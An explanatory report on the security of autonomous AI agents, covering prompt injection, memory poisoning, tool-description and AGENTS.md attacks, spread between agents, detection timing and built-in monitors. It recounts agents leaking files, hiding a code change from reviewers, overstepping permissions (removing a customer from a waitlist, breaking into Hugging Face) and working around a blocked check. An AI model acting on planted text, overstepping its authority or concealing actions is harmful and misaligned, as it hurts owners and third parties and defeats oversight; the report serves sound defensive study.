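# Security of autonomous AI systems: detection time, new vulnerabilities and built-in monitoring

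## Compromised agents and how their detection is timed

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human approval of each step. People use agents to sort email, write and test code, book appointments and search company files, using real accounts and passwords. An outsider may gain control of an agent, or an agent may exceed what its owner permitted even though nobody manipulated it. In either case, the harm can continue until somebody notices. It is hard to say how long that takes, because people who report such events start and stop timing at different points.

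### How an agent works

The idea of an agent predates language models. In 2003 Russell and Norvig described an agent as a system that maps a sequence of percepts to rational actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies the same description to current designs, with observations of the environment as the percepts and tool calls as the actions. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a more practical definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where an agent system is at least one generative model together with "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools.

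The model takes in text and produces text. Its instructions are also text, with the developer's standing instructions followed by the user's request. Tools are functions, such as a file search or a command to send a message, that the scaffolding runs when the model's output calls for them. Memory is whatever the system stores and feeds back to the model later, sometimes in another session after several weeks. Credentials are the keys and tokens the agent uses to log in to other services, and they largely determine how much damage a mistake or an attack can do. For example, a mail server that receives a valid token will send the message regardless of who or what wrote it.

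An agent runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the model receives its context, which contains the instructions, tool descriptions and a record of what the agent has done and read so far. The model then either calls a tool or stops. If it calls a tool, the scaffolding runs the call and appends the result to the context, and the next round begins. *AgentSys* (2026) writes this as cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ, where cₖ is the context after round k, τₖ is the trace of that round and ⊕ means "append". Text that enters the context in round two is therefore still there in round nine and can influence every decision in between.

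That would matter less if models could reliably distinguish instructions from information. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to the way developers generally build agents, combining trusted instructions and outside data in a single input. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it, such as in an email, file or web page, and wording it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues, among others, with introducing the "indirect" form, in which the attacker has no access to the conversation between user and agent. An agent is compromised once an outsider's instructions, data or code steer what it does.

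### From a hostile email to a leaked document

In a hypothetical case, a small engineering firm gives its office manager, Maria, an AI assistant that can read her inbox, search the firm's shared drive and send messages with attachments. On Monday morning she receives an email that looks like a supplier's price list but contains, near the bottom, a paragraph instructing the assistant to find the firm's current tender document and send it to an outside address.

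Nothing happens for three days. On Thursday afternoon, Maria asks the assistant to go through the week's supplier mail and draft replies. The assistant works in rounds, using only the kinds of calls it makes every day. In the first round, it fetches the messages, and the hostile paragraph enters its context with the rest. In the second, it searches the shared drive for the tender document and retrieves it, which Maria's credentials allow. In the third, it sends the file. Then it returns to the replies, and Maria receives a tidy set of drafts.

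Researchers have demonstrated very similar chains on real products. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker sent a crafted email, and when the user later asked Copilot a question, internal data left the company in a web request without anyone clicking on anything. The delay is even clearer in a Google Gemini case reported in The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). The security firm Miggo hid instructions in a calendar invitation, where they had no effect until the user asked an innocent question about the day's meetings. Gemini then copied private meeting details into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company set-ups, and gave the user a harmless answer.

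Both companies have since fixed the flaws, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. These cases establish that the chain works, but not how long a real victim would have taken to notice, since the people who found the leak had caused it themselves.

An attacker can also send more than one email. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times on an agent built on a model from October 2024, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The model is old and these percentages are out of date, but repeated attempts probably still give attackers an advantage.

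### Three situations that reports mix

Maria's assistant is a case of compromise: an outsider manipulated somebody else's agent.

An agent can also exceed its permissions with no outsider involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes in Australia. The assistant made unapproved changes to the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports on a coding assistant that failed to find its configuration file during a routine review, collected the computer's variables in bulk and exposed live passwords. Both accounts come from the trade press, so their details deserve some caution. Security agencies call this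 pattern specification gaming, where an agent meets the literal terms of its goal through a shortcut nobody wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

People also use agents as weapons against others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, which Anthropic attributes to Russian espionage, agents modified and rebuilt the malware whenever a security product detected it. The targets included more than 20 organisations. Across these operations, people still chose whom to attack and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Such an agent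 does what its operator wants, so it is neither compromised nor disobedient. NIST made the same distinction in its request for information, which asked about attacks on agents and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models but excluded the misuse of agents for cyberattacks.

The categories are easy to confuse from outside. In July 2026, agents running at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. For Hugging Face, this was an intrusion like any other. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. By that account, the incident was unauthorised action without an attacker.

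Compromise and unprompted overreach leave similar traces. Suppose Maria's assistant had received no hostile email but had attached the tender document to a reply because a supplier asked about the project. The record would again contain a file search, an outgoing attachment and valid credentials, and would differ only in what the agent had read beforehand. A program that monitors outgoing files could catch either event, so evidence about how quickly people notice one is relevant to the other.

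An agent's mistakes don't provide the same evidence as an attack, though. An attacker can choose when to act, disguise the traffic and try again after a failure. An agent that makes a mistake usually does none of this, although the six agencies also report that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions. A detector that searches for hostile text will miss mistakes that don't involve any. Cases of weaponised agents are even less comparable, because the victim sees only an intruder, and the attacker or the company that supplies the model holds the records of what the agent did.

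### Six moments and the clocks between them

Here is Maria's case again with times attached, all of them invented.

| Moment | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Content planted | Day 1, 09:00 | The hostile email arrives |
| First deviating action | Day 4, 14:00 | The assistant finds the tender document and sends it out |
| First alert | Day 4, 15:00 | A mail filter flags an attachment to an unfamiliar address; a technician takes it for routine and closes the ticket |
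| Recognition | Day 25, 14:00 | After a puzzled call from the client, the technician reads the assistant's records and finds the hostile paragraph |
| Containment | Day 25, 17:00 | The firm revokes the assistant's credentials and switches it off |
| Notice to those harmed | Day 29, 14:00 | The firm tells the client that the document leaked |

Time to deviation runs from the planting of the hostile content to the agent's first action that serves it. Here it was three days and five hours, during which the only visible sign was an odd email. Detection time runs from the first compromised or unauthorised action until someone recognises it as such, which took 21 days. The filter's alert does not end detection time, because the technician did not understand it. Containment time runs from the first alert until the agent can do no further harm. This took 21 days and two hours, nearly all of which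 passed before anyone knew there was something to contain. The client heard about the leak 25 days after it happened.

Both the company that sold the mail filter and the client can truthfully give different detection times for the same leak. The seller can claim that its product took one hour, counting from the leak to the alert, while the client can complain that the firm took three weeks, counting from the leak to its recognition. Comparing the two figures as if they measured the same thing leads to the wrong conclusion about the filter or the firm.

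Dwell time, the security industry's usual measure, is the number of days an intruder is inside a system before being detected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the global median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11. The measure is hard to apply to Maria's case because it is not obvious when the attacker was "inside". Counting from the arrival of the email to recognition gives a little over 24 days, and counting from the first deviating action gives 21. When an agent oversteps with no attacker, there is no planted content or intruder, so detection time can be counted only from the agent's own action or from an alert.

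Real cases also have gaps between an attack, its detection and its diagnosis. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the detection of "suspicious activity" to mid-September of that year and attributes the finding that it was espionage to a later investigation. Even a prompt alert can come too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs sent disguised code to an agent called Manus, which warned its owner only after running the code.

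An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity on 27 June. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in on 20 July. Detection came six days after the break-in ended, and the connection with Hugging Face came 23 days after the June alert, which concerned earlier activity in the same research environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the longer period, in which the company missed or failed to act on several signs.

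Deleting the email would not have been enough to contain the attack if the assistant had already copied the hostile paragraph into its stored memory. This technique is called memory poisoning when an attacker plans it. Containment also does not repair damage already done, such as the customer's lost place on the gym's waiting list.

### Logs, monitors and the moment of their arrival

A log is a stored record of what an agent read, decided and did. Within minutes of the leak at Maria's firm, the log held everything needed to explain it, but nobody opened it for three weeks. Even a diligent reader can struggle with such logs, because, as the agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance point out, they are very large and often repetitive and loosely structured. The agencies also describe a scenario in which an attacker works through a trusted purchasing agent, so the log entries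 look legitimate and delay detection. Detection also depends on where the log is kept. In ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's research agent, the request that carried the data away came from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request could therefore be missing from the user's browser and from their company's records of its own machines.

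A monitor is a person or program that examines an agent's activity and can stop it or raise an alert. In advice dated 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) rightly lists live monitoring, alerts, logging and means to halt an agent as separate items, because a firm can easily have one without the others. Maria's firm had a log and a filter that raised alerts, but no way to hold the attachment until someone had looked at it. Its technician had also seen many harmless alerts. A monitor's false positive rate, the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, therefore affects detection time even when the monitor catches the harmful event.

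A designed-in control is a restriction, record or monitor that is part of a system's structure before anyone first uses it. An added control is one attached to a system already in use, without changing that structure. If the firm bought the mail filter a year after the assistant, the filter is an added control. If the developer had built the assistant to require Maria's approval before sending a file in any task where it had read outside mail, that would be a designed-in control. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives another example of a designed-in control, credentials that expire quickly and work for only one task, which leave an attacker little time and little access even after a successful injection. The six agencies recommend several more, including logging by default and agents that cannot write to their own logs, and they want developers to integrate such measures before deployment.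 Their guidance supports this with reasoning and invented scenarios, but it contains no measurements of how much sooner anyone detects a failure as a result.

Three questions are therefore open. How long do compromises and unauthorised actions go unnoticed, counting from the first such action? Which routes of attack exist because an agent reads, remembers and acts by itself? And do logs and controls that developers design in from the start work better than those that operators add after deployment? Design arguments, controlled experiments, incident reports and surveys all bear on the answers, but time tends to be measured differently in each.

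## How autonomy opens new routes of attack

If an outsider manipulates a chatbot, the user gets a wrong answer and can ignore it, but a manipulated agent may have sent a file before the user can intervene. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes this as a shift from incorrect text to incorrect actions. Ordinary programs also act, but a programmer has fixed in advance what they can do and when. Maria's AI assistant is useful because it can choose its next step. For example, it can read a message and then decide to search the shared drive, which her firm's mail filter cannot do.

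A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into it or get something out. According to the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, every component of an agent adds to that surface, including its tools, its memory and the outside data it reads. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of those partners, named privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the new risks when it announced the guidance. Any new software adds components, so the case that agents are different depends on how an attack passes through those components and why the result looks like normal work.

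### Instructions and data in one stream

Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written website inserts visitors' text directly into its queries, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately, as a value, so the database never runs it as a command.

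In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models lack the separation between instructions and data that databases have. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. Nothing in that operation separates a developer's tokens from a stranger's. In his example, a recruitment system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training models to give it less weight. However, training only makes a model likely to follow such marks, whereas a database enforces the separation every time.

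An agent is supposed to rank its developer's instructions above those of the operator (the organisation that runs it), the operator's above the user's, and all of these above anything it finds in the outside world. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that most implementations do not enforce this order, because tool results enter the context without a label showing how far to trust them. The survey calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every tool-related attack in its collection to it. A single author devised the category and sorted the papers, so the claim about every attack deserves some caution. The mechanism is well supported, however, and CAISI identified the same one in its hijacking tests.

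The attacker therefore only needs to place text where the agent will look. Nothing crashes and no input is malformed, since Maria asked the assistant to read mail. Filters that search for known hostile phrases offer limited protection because an attacker can word the same request in many ways.

### The confused deputy

Hostile text is harmful mainly because the agent can act on it with somebody else's authority. Computer scientists knew about the problem of software acting with another party's authority long before language models existed.

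*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a mishap about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the operating system allowed it to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers who used the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging notes. One customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

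The compiler had permission to change the billing file even though the customer did not. It held authority from both the customer and Tymshare, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. Nobody had broken in, and the code that wrote the notes had been correct when its programmer wrote it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. To misdirect the notes, the customer would have needed a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

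Maria's assistant is in a similar position because it holds her authority and reads requests from anyone who can email her. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem as an authorised agent being used in a way nobody intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies three differences from Hardy's case. First, an agent's choice depends on its prompt and can vary between runs, while a compiler follows fixed code. Second, authority reaches the final action through a chain of users, operators, agents and services. Third, the hostile request arrives inside a document or email rather than as an explicit command to a program.

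In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the money is sent. The payment service can check who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's text prompted the call.

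Researchers also use the term for a slightly different fault, in which a genuine user lacks a permission that the agent has. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who is not allowed to access the salary database asks an agent to show everybody's salary. The agent is allowed to access it, and it answers. A developer can largely fix this by making the agent act with the employee's permissions instead of its own. That fix would not help Maria, who is entitled to open the tender document and send email. Her assistant would need to act with the permissions of whoever wrote the text it was following, which is much harder to determine.

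*DelegateGuard* (2026) shows that capabilities that narrow an agent's authority each time it delegates a task can stop data from reaching outside destinations that the grant does not cover. It also proves that a check that ignores the content and quantity of the data cannot prevent a leak to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. If Maria's assistant may send attachments to a supplier, a permission check alone cannot distinguish a signed order from the tender document.

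### Memory that outlives the session

Without stored memory, an injection usually ends when the session does. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) explain that an injection can persist when the agent automatically writes outside content to a store and later retrieves it. One successful injection can then affect sessions unrelated to the original document.

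*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* illustrates the route with an imaginary customer-support agent. A customer complains about a missing refund and attaches a receipt as a PDF. The file contains an instruction, in tiny text, to remember that the agent should approve a certain customer's refunds above $500 without verification. The agent handles the complaint normally and includes the instruction in its stored summary. When a new refund request arrives six weeks later, the agent retrieves that summary as relevant background and approves a fraudulent payment of $2,000.

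The attacker controlled only the PDF. The agent's mistake was to trust its own notes, which agents also do in normal use so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Writing a summary and consulting it later both look routine, because support agents do this all day. Experimenters have planted memory entries like this with high success rates.

Memory systems give an attacker further openings after the first write. Many condense older notes into general statements, and a false claim can end up recorded as an established fact. If several agents share a store, a bad entry from one can reach the others. But defenders have an advantage, as Xu and colleagues point out, because an operator can inspect, filter or delete a stored note without changing the model. A harmful habit trained into the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) is harder to find and remove.

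### Configuration files and tool descriptions

Developers give an agent instructions in text that it loads before or during a task, such as tool descriptions, plug-ins, and files that explain a project's conventions. The agent treats this text as guidance from its owner, so anyone who can change it has more influence over the agent than someone who sends it an ordinary email.

A hostile supplier can add instructions to a tool's description, which the model reads to decide which tool to call. These instructions enter the context before the user has typed anything, and few users will ever read the descriptions of the tools they install. Agents often obtain tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers created for this protocol in public repositories between November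 2024 and February 2026. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites a study of several hundred tool servers that found hostile instructions in the descriptions of 5% of them. The study had not yet passed peer review, so this figure is preliminary.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration attack on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex reads a file called AGENTS.md for instructions from a project's owners. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their flaws, wrote a small program that printed a greeting and a library that the program used. In the scenario, a developer asked Codex to change the greeting.

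The library checked whether it was running in Codex's environment and did nothing if it was not, so a developer testing it elsewhere would have seen only normal behaviour. Inside Codex, it wrote its own AGENTS.md file with instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of its explanations. Codex followed the instructions and also inserted a comment with a request that other AI systems not mention the delay when they summarised the change, in an attempt to hide it from human reviewers.

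NVIDIA states that the attack needs a malicious library already running code in the build environment. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. This is a serious objection, because a hostile library that ships with a program could cause the delay itself. But using the agent still helps the attacker, because it puts the change in the project's own source code, where it remains even if somebody later removes the library, and gives the reviewer a false account. A reviewer who read the code line by line would find the delay, so the attack is most dangerous to teams that rely on the agent's summary.

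### Messages between agents

In many systems, one agent plans a task and hands parts of it to other agents, which report back. Each message enters another model's context as text, so an attacker who compromises one agent can try to reach the next through the compromised agent's ordinary output. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this tends to work because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind the instructions they receive. The paper also notes that models implicitly trust the output of the agents before them in the chain.

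Digital signatures can prove which agent sent a message, but not that the agent is free of an attacker's influence. If the receiving agent has broader permissions than its task requires, a weakness in a simple email-reading agent can lead to an unauthorized payment or a deleted database. Each agent, examined separately, appears to have followed another agent's request.

Compromise can also spread between agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* models this with a calculation from epidemiology. Suppose that, by passing on hostile text, each compromised mail agent compromises an average of 0.5 mail agents and one coding agent, and each compromised coding agent compromises an average of 0.5 coding agents and one mail agent. Neither type could sustain the spread alone, but together they can, because ten compromised agents of each type compromise fifteen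 of each in the next round. The paper's example, which also uses invented rates, has a growth factor of 1.092 per generation, enough for slow early growth. In that example, isolating agents from outside content and restricting what they store reduces the factor to 0.381, so the spread dies out.

Groups of agents are harder to contain even without such a spread. If an operator shuts down a supervising agent, the agents it delegated work to may keep running, a failure that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls "orphaned instances". The harm can then continue even if the alert was prompt and the operator responded correctly. Agents can also use messages to coordinate without an outsider having planted anything, as they did in the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

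### Permitted actions that combine into a forbidden one

Maria's assistant is allowed to read the tender document and to send email. A system that checks each call separately will approve both, even though together they leak the document. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* calls this semantic privilege escalation, in which each action in a sequence is authorised but their joint effect exceeds what anybody meant to allow. Unlike ordinary privilege escalation, where an intruder exploits a software flaw to gain rights, it requires no such flaw because the agent already has all the rights it uses.

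The forbidden result can also be a piece of information. Database researchers have long known that the answers to harmless questions can be combined to reveal something harmful. For example, someone allowed to see only totals can work out the newest employee's salary by subtracting the combined salary of everyone else in the department from the department's total. Surapani and colleagues see a related danger in agents that combine calendars, locations, messages and contacts, because together these can reveal a relationship that no single source discloses. Established database defences, such as adding random noise to answers, do not transfer directly to an agent that reads whole documents and reasons about them in prose. Their review lists limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

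An attacker can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of calls, but an agent can also make such a sequence by itself while pursuing a legitimate goal. A control that examines only one call at a time will miss both.

### When an attack takes effect

Attacks can stay hidden much longer on some routes than on others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* sorts attacks by how much time passes between someone introducing hostile content and that content doing harm.

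| Class | Gap before the harm | Example | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, instantaneous | None, within a single call to the model | A web page changes the agent's next action | That call |
| T2, session-persistent | Within one session | A false statement early in a task distorts the plan | The session's log |
| T3, cross-session | At least one session boundary, by way of stored memory | The planted refund rule | Two sessions and the memory store |
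| T4, not bound to sessions | Open-ended | Behaviour trained into the model that waits for a trigger, or gradual drift with no planted text | The model's weights or training data, or trends over hundreds of sessions |

These classes depend more on the structure of an attack than on how much time passes. The hostile email to Maria sat in her inbox for three days, but the assistant read it and acted on it in the same session, so the case belongs in one of the two fastest classes. A poisoned memory that took effect in a new session would count as T3, even if only ten minutes had passed.

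A cross-session attack like the refund fraud is hard to reconstruct because the evidence is split between two logs. The first session's log contains a complaint, a PDF and a routine summary, but no fraud. The second session's log contains a retrieved note and a refund, with no sign of the PDF. An investigator needs both logs and a reason to connect them. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the first is gone by the time the money leaves in week six. Even a good monitor has little chance of connecting the two sessions if it examines only one at a time.

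This partly results from how developers build memory. If each stored note recorded where its information came from, the second session would include a pointer to the stranger's PDF. The entry might still deceive the agent, but an investigator could trace it to the PDF. The survey also recommends auditing memory across sessions.

Attacks in the T4 class can be harder still. A model may behave well throughout testing and change only when it encounters a particular trigger. The survey cites experiments in which standard safety training did not remove such behaviour. Gradual drift leaves no hostile document to find. An agent that keeps reading slanted sources may slowly build up a slanted memory, and the change shows up only in statistics covering many sessions.

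Researchers have concentrated on the faster attacks. The survey sorted 116 papers by system layer and timing, counting a paper more than once if it covered several classes. Of the 144 entries, 105 concern the faster attacks (T1 and T2). None of the benchmarks the survey examined tests the slower ones (T3 and T4). The survey judges these neglected attacks to be the most severe, based on their possible consequences rather than measured damage.

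### How small risks accumulate

Even if each outside document is very unlikely to poison an agent's memory, an agent reads a great many of them. Xu and colleagues express this with a simple model. Let p be the probability that one interaction with outside content leaves a poisoned entry that the agent could later retrieve, and let N be the number of interactions. The chance that a single interaction leaves no such entry is 1 − p. If the interactions are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one poisoned entry is

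1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is 9.5% after 100 interactions and 95% after 3,000. An assistant that saves notes from 50 outside messages each working day would reach 1,000 in four weeks. This value of p is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At p = 0.00001, the chance after 1,000 interactions is about 1%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because attackers choose targets. Suppose they attack one firm in ten, with p = 0.01 at those firms and zero at the rest. The average across all firms is still 0.001. After 1,000 interactions, nearly every targeted firm has a poisoned entry and no other firm does, so the overall share is about 10% instead of 63%. When exposure is uneven, the formula can overstate the risk for a typical firm and understate it for a target.

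If thousands of agents across different firms install the same plug-in or read the same shared memory, one hostile change can reach all of them at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes this correlated exposure and adds that the person who triggers a dormant instruction need not be the one who planted it. A company that calculates each agent's risk separately would badly underestimate the chance that many will fail on the same day.

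The formula also assumes that nobody detects or deletes anything. Suppose an agent keeps only the notes from its latest 100 interactions. The chance that it has ever stored a poisoned entry still climbs to 63% after 1,000 interactions, but the chance that it holds one at any moment stays at about 9.5%. Deletion limits how long an entry can do harm, but it may come too late if the agent has already acted on it.

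A poisoned entry causes harm only if the agent retrieves it, follows it and has enough authority to do damage. If only one poisoned entry in ten meets these conditions, p falls to 0.0001 for harmful entries, and the chance of at least one after 1,000 interactions returns to about 9.5%. Xu and colleagues present the model as conditional, not as an estimate of risk in real deployments. It is useful mainly as a warning that a defence with a failure rate of one in a thousand may be inadequate for an agent that reads constantly.

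### Old faults in new software

A sceptic could argue that none of this is really new. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, Hardy's compiler is older, and attackers were hiding hostile code in software libraries before agents used them. Surapani and colleagues concede that no individual security principle in their review is new, and OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA rests on much the same reasoning. The longest attack chains also remain partly hypothetical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public case, in evidence up to 5 August 2026, of a dormant instruction spreading through many agents and then causing destruction when triggered.

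The objection is correct about excessive permissions. An agent with access to the whole shared drive is dangerous for the same reason as any other program with that access, and the advice to grant only the access a task requires applies unchanged. The objection is also largely correct about hostile libraries and plug-ins, where familiar measures such as fixing the exact version of each library remain useful.

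SQL injection became rare because programmers had a reliable way to separate instructions from data, and after a decade of breaches, software tools made it the default. David C argues that a similar wave of breaches may follow as companies add language models to most of their software, but that there may never be a comparable fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In the original confused deputy case, Hardy could identify the two kinds of file the compiler wrote and give each its own authority. A language model has no fixed places in its code where a programmer could attach the right permission to each request.

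Malicious programs have long used delay and concealment too, by waiting for a set date or hiding their files. With an agent, however, the dormant part can be an ordinary sentence in a memory store, and a scanner for malicious code won't recognise it. The agent may also write the report its supervisor relies on, as Codex did in NVIDIA's demonstration. The old remedies can limit what a compromised agent can do, but somebody still has to notice the compromise.

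## Why it matters when monitoring is added: the argument from design

An agent's developer decides what it records, which of its actions pass through a check and whose credentials it uses. If those decisions don't allow for a monitor, one that an operator buys later may miss most of what matters. Security engineers have argued since the early 1970s that protection has to be part of a system's design. They gave several reasons, some of which apply to agents much better than others.

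### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's findings on the problem. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs. Such a user could take over the commercial operating systems of the time, because their designers had planned only for accidents. Every team of authorised attackers the panel knew of had broken in. Anderson concluded that a system designed without security had "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit".

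The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what the user may do. The system must always invoke the monitor, which must be protected from tampering and small enough to test completely. Anderson showed how a Honeywell computer failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, which worked on the user's behalf with that confinement suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test fully.

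*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Another, least privilege, gives each program and user only the permissions needed for the job, which limits the damage from a mistake and leaves an investigator fewer programs to examine.

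Another of their principles, that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, affects how quickly people notice errors. If a designer forgets a rule in such a system, someone who should have access is refused and complains. In a system that allows everything no rule forbids, a forgotten rule lets in people who should be kept out, and nobody may notice during normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but is not necessarily unsafe.

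### From memory accesses to tool calls

For an agent, the action to check is usually a tool call. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a reference monitor does this. Let sₖ be the recorded state of the system before step k, and tₖ the call that the model proposes. The monitor suspends the call and works out the state that would follow,

s′ₖ₊₁ = Δ(sₖ, tₖ),

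where Δ is a function that takes a state and a call and gives the next state. The monitor then applies its policy to s′ₖ₊₁. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor discards it, the tool does not run, and the agent receives an explanation so that it can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and the projected state becomes the current one.

Suppose Maria's firm had such a monitor, with a policy against sending attachments to unfamiliar addresses in any task where the assistant has read outside mail. When the assistant opens the week's messages, the state changes to "outside mail read". The monitor still allows the assistant to search the shared drive. But the proposed message to the attacker would produce a forbidden state, so the monitor blocks it, however persuasive the hostile paragraph was.

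The monitor has to be outside the model for this to work. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents to operating systems, points out that hostile text can override a rule in the prompt. An outside check is not enough if some actions bypass it, or if the check is itself a language model that reads text the agent controls.

Developers can plan for all of this before an agent's first task. An operator who starts later might do worse for five reasons.

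### Events that nobody recorded

An operator who switches on logging today gets no record of what the agent did yesterday. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally. It considers rules that a program can check against a log, such as "every email containing customer data needs prior approval". The check can find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. If none of the relevant entries has a field for approvals, only the last result is possible, however many entries the log has.

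A step missing from the log can also make a suspicious action look normal. In one of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message. A person then approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the database query and the final email, a reviewer can't see that the agent may have worked around the check.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, looked for such gaps in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, by comparing copies of the computer's disk from before and after each action. OpenClaw kept detailed transcripts that included the arguments and results of its tool calls. But it did not store the exact context that the model had received, and its clean-up routine deleted runtime logs more than 24 hours old, some of which listed the tools available to the model.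 An investigator who arrives a week later can therefore establish much of what the agent did but only approximate what information the model had. Running the agent again does not fill this gap, because the same input can produce different actions.

The loss is not always total. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part of a joint text. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in the main tests, but only about 22% to 24% in a harder test that removed all agent identifiers. The method cannot check whether an agent followed a policy, and it works only if it is in place before the agents write the text.

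### Labels that have to arrive with the data

Provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, is easiest to attach when the data enters the system. In the refund fraud, nothing in the stored note showed that it came from a stranger's PDF.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports the argument that a retrieval system added later has no place to store which notes justified which action, so an auditor has to guess. Searching old files for the same words may help, but agents often summarise what they read, and a summary may share few words with the original.

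An agent also has to preserve labels when it combines several sources. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a system, ADEPT, that tracked the classification of every file used to create a new one and gave the new file the highest of them. An agent could track trust in its memory the same way, so that a summary of two internal reports and a stranger's email gets the email's low rating. If the agent merges the three without labels, an operator cannot reliably separate them afterward.

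Labels added early can still be wrong. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls, warns that a trusted search tool can return text written by an attacker. A label that names only the tool would make that text look safe, so the developer also needs to record who wrote it.

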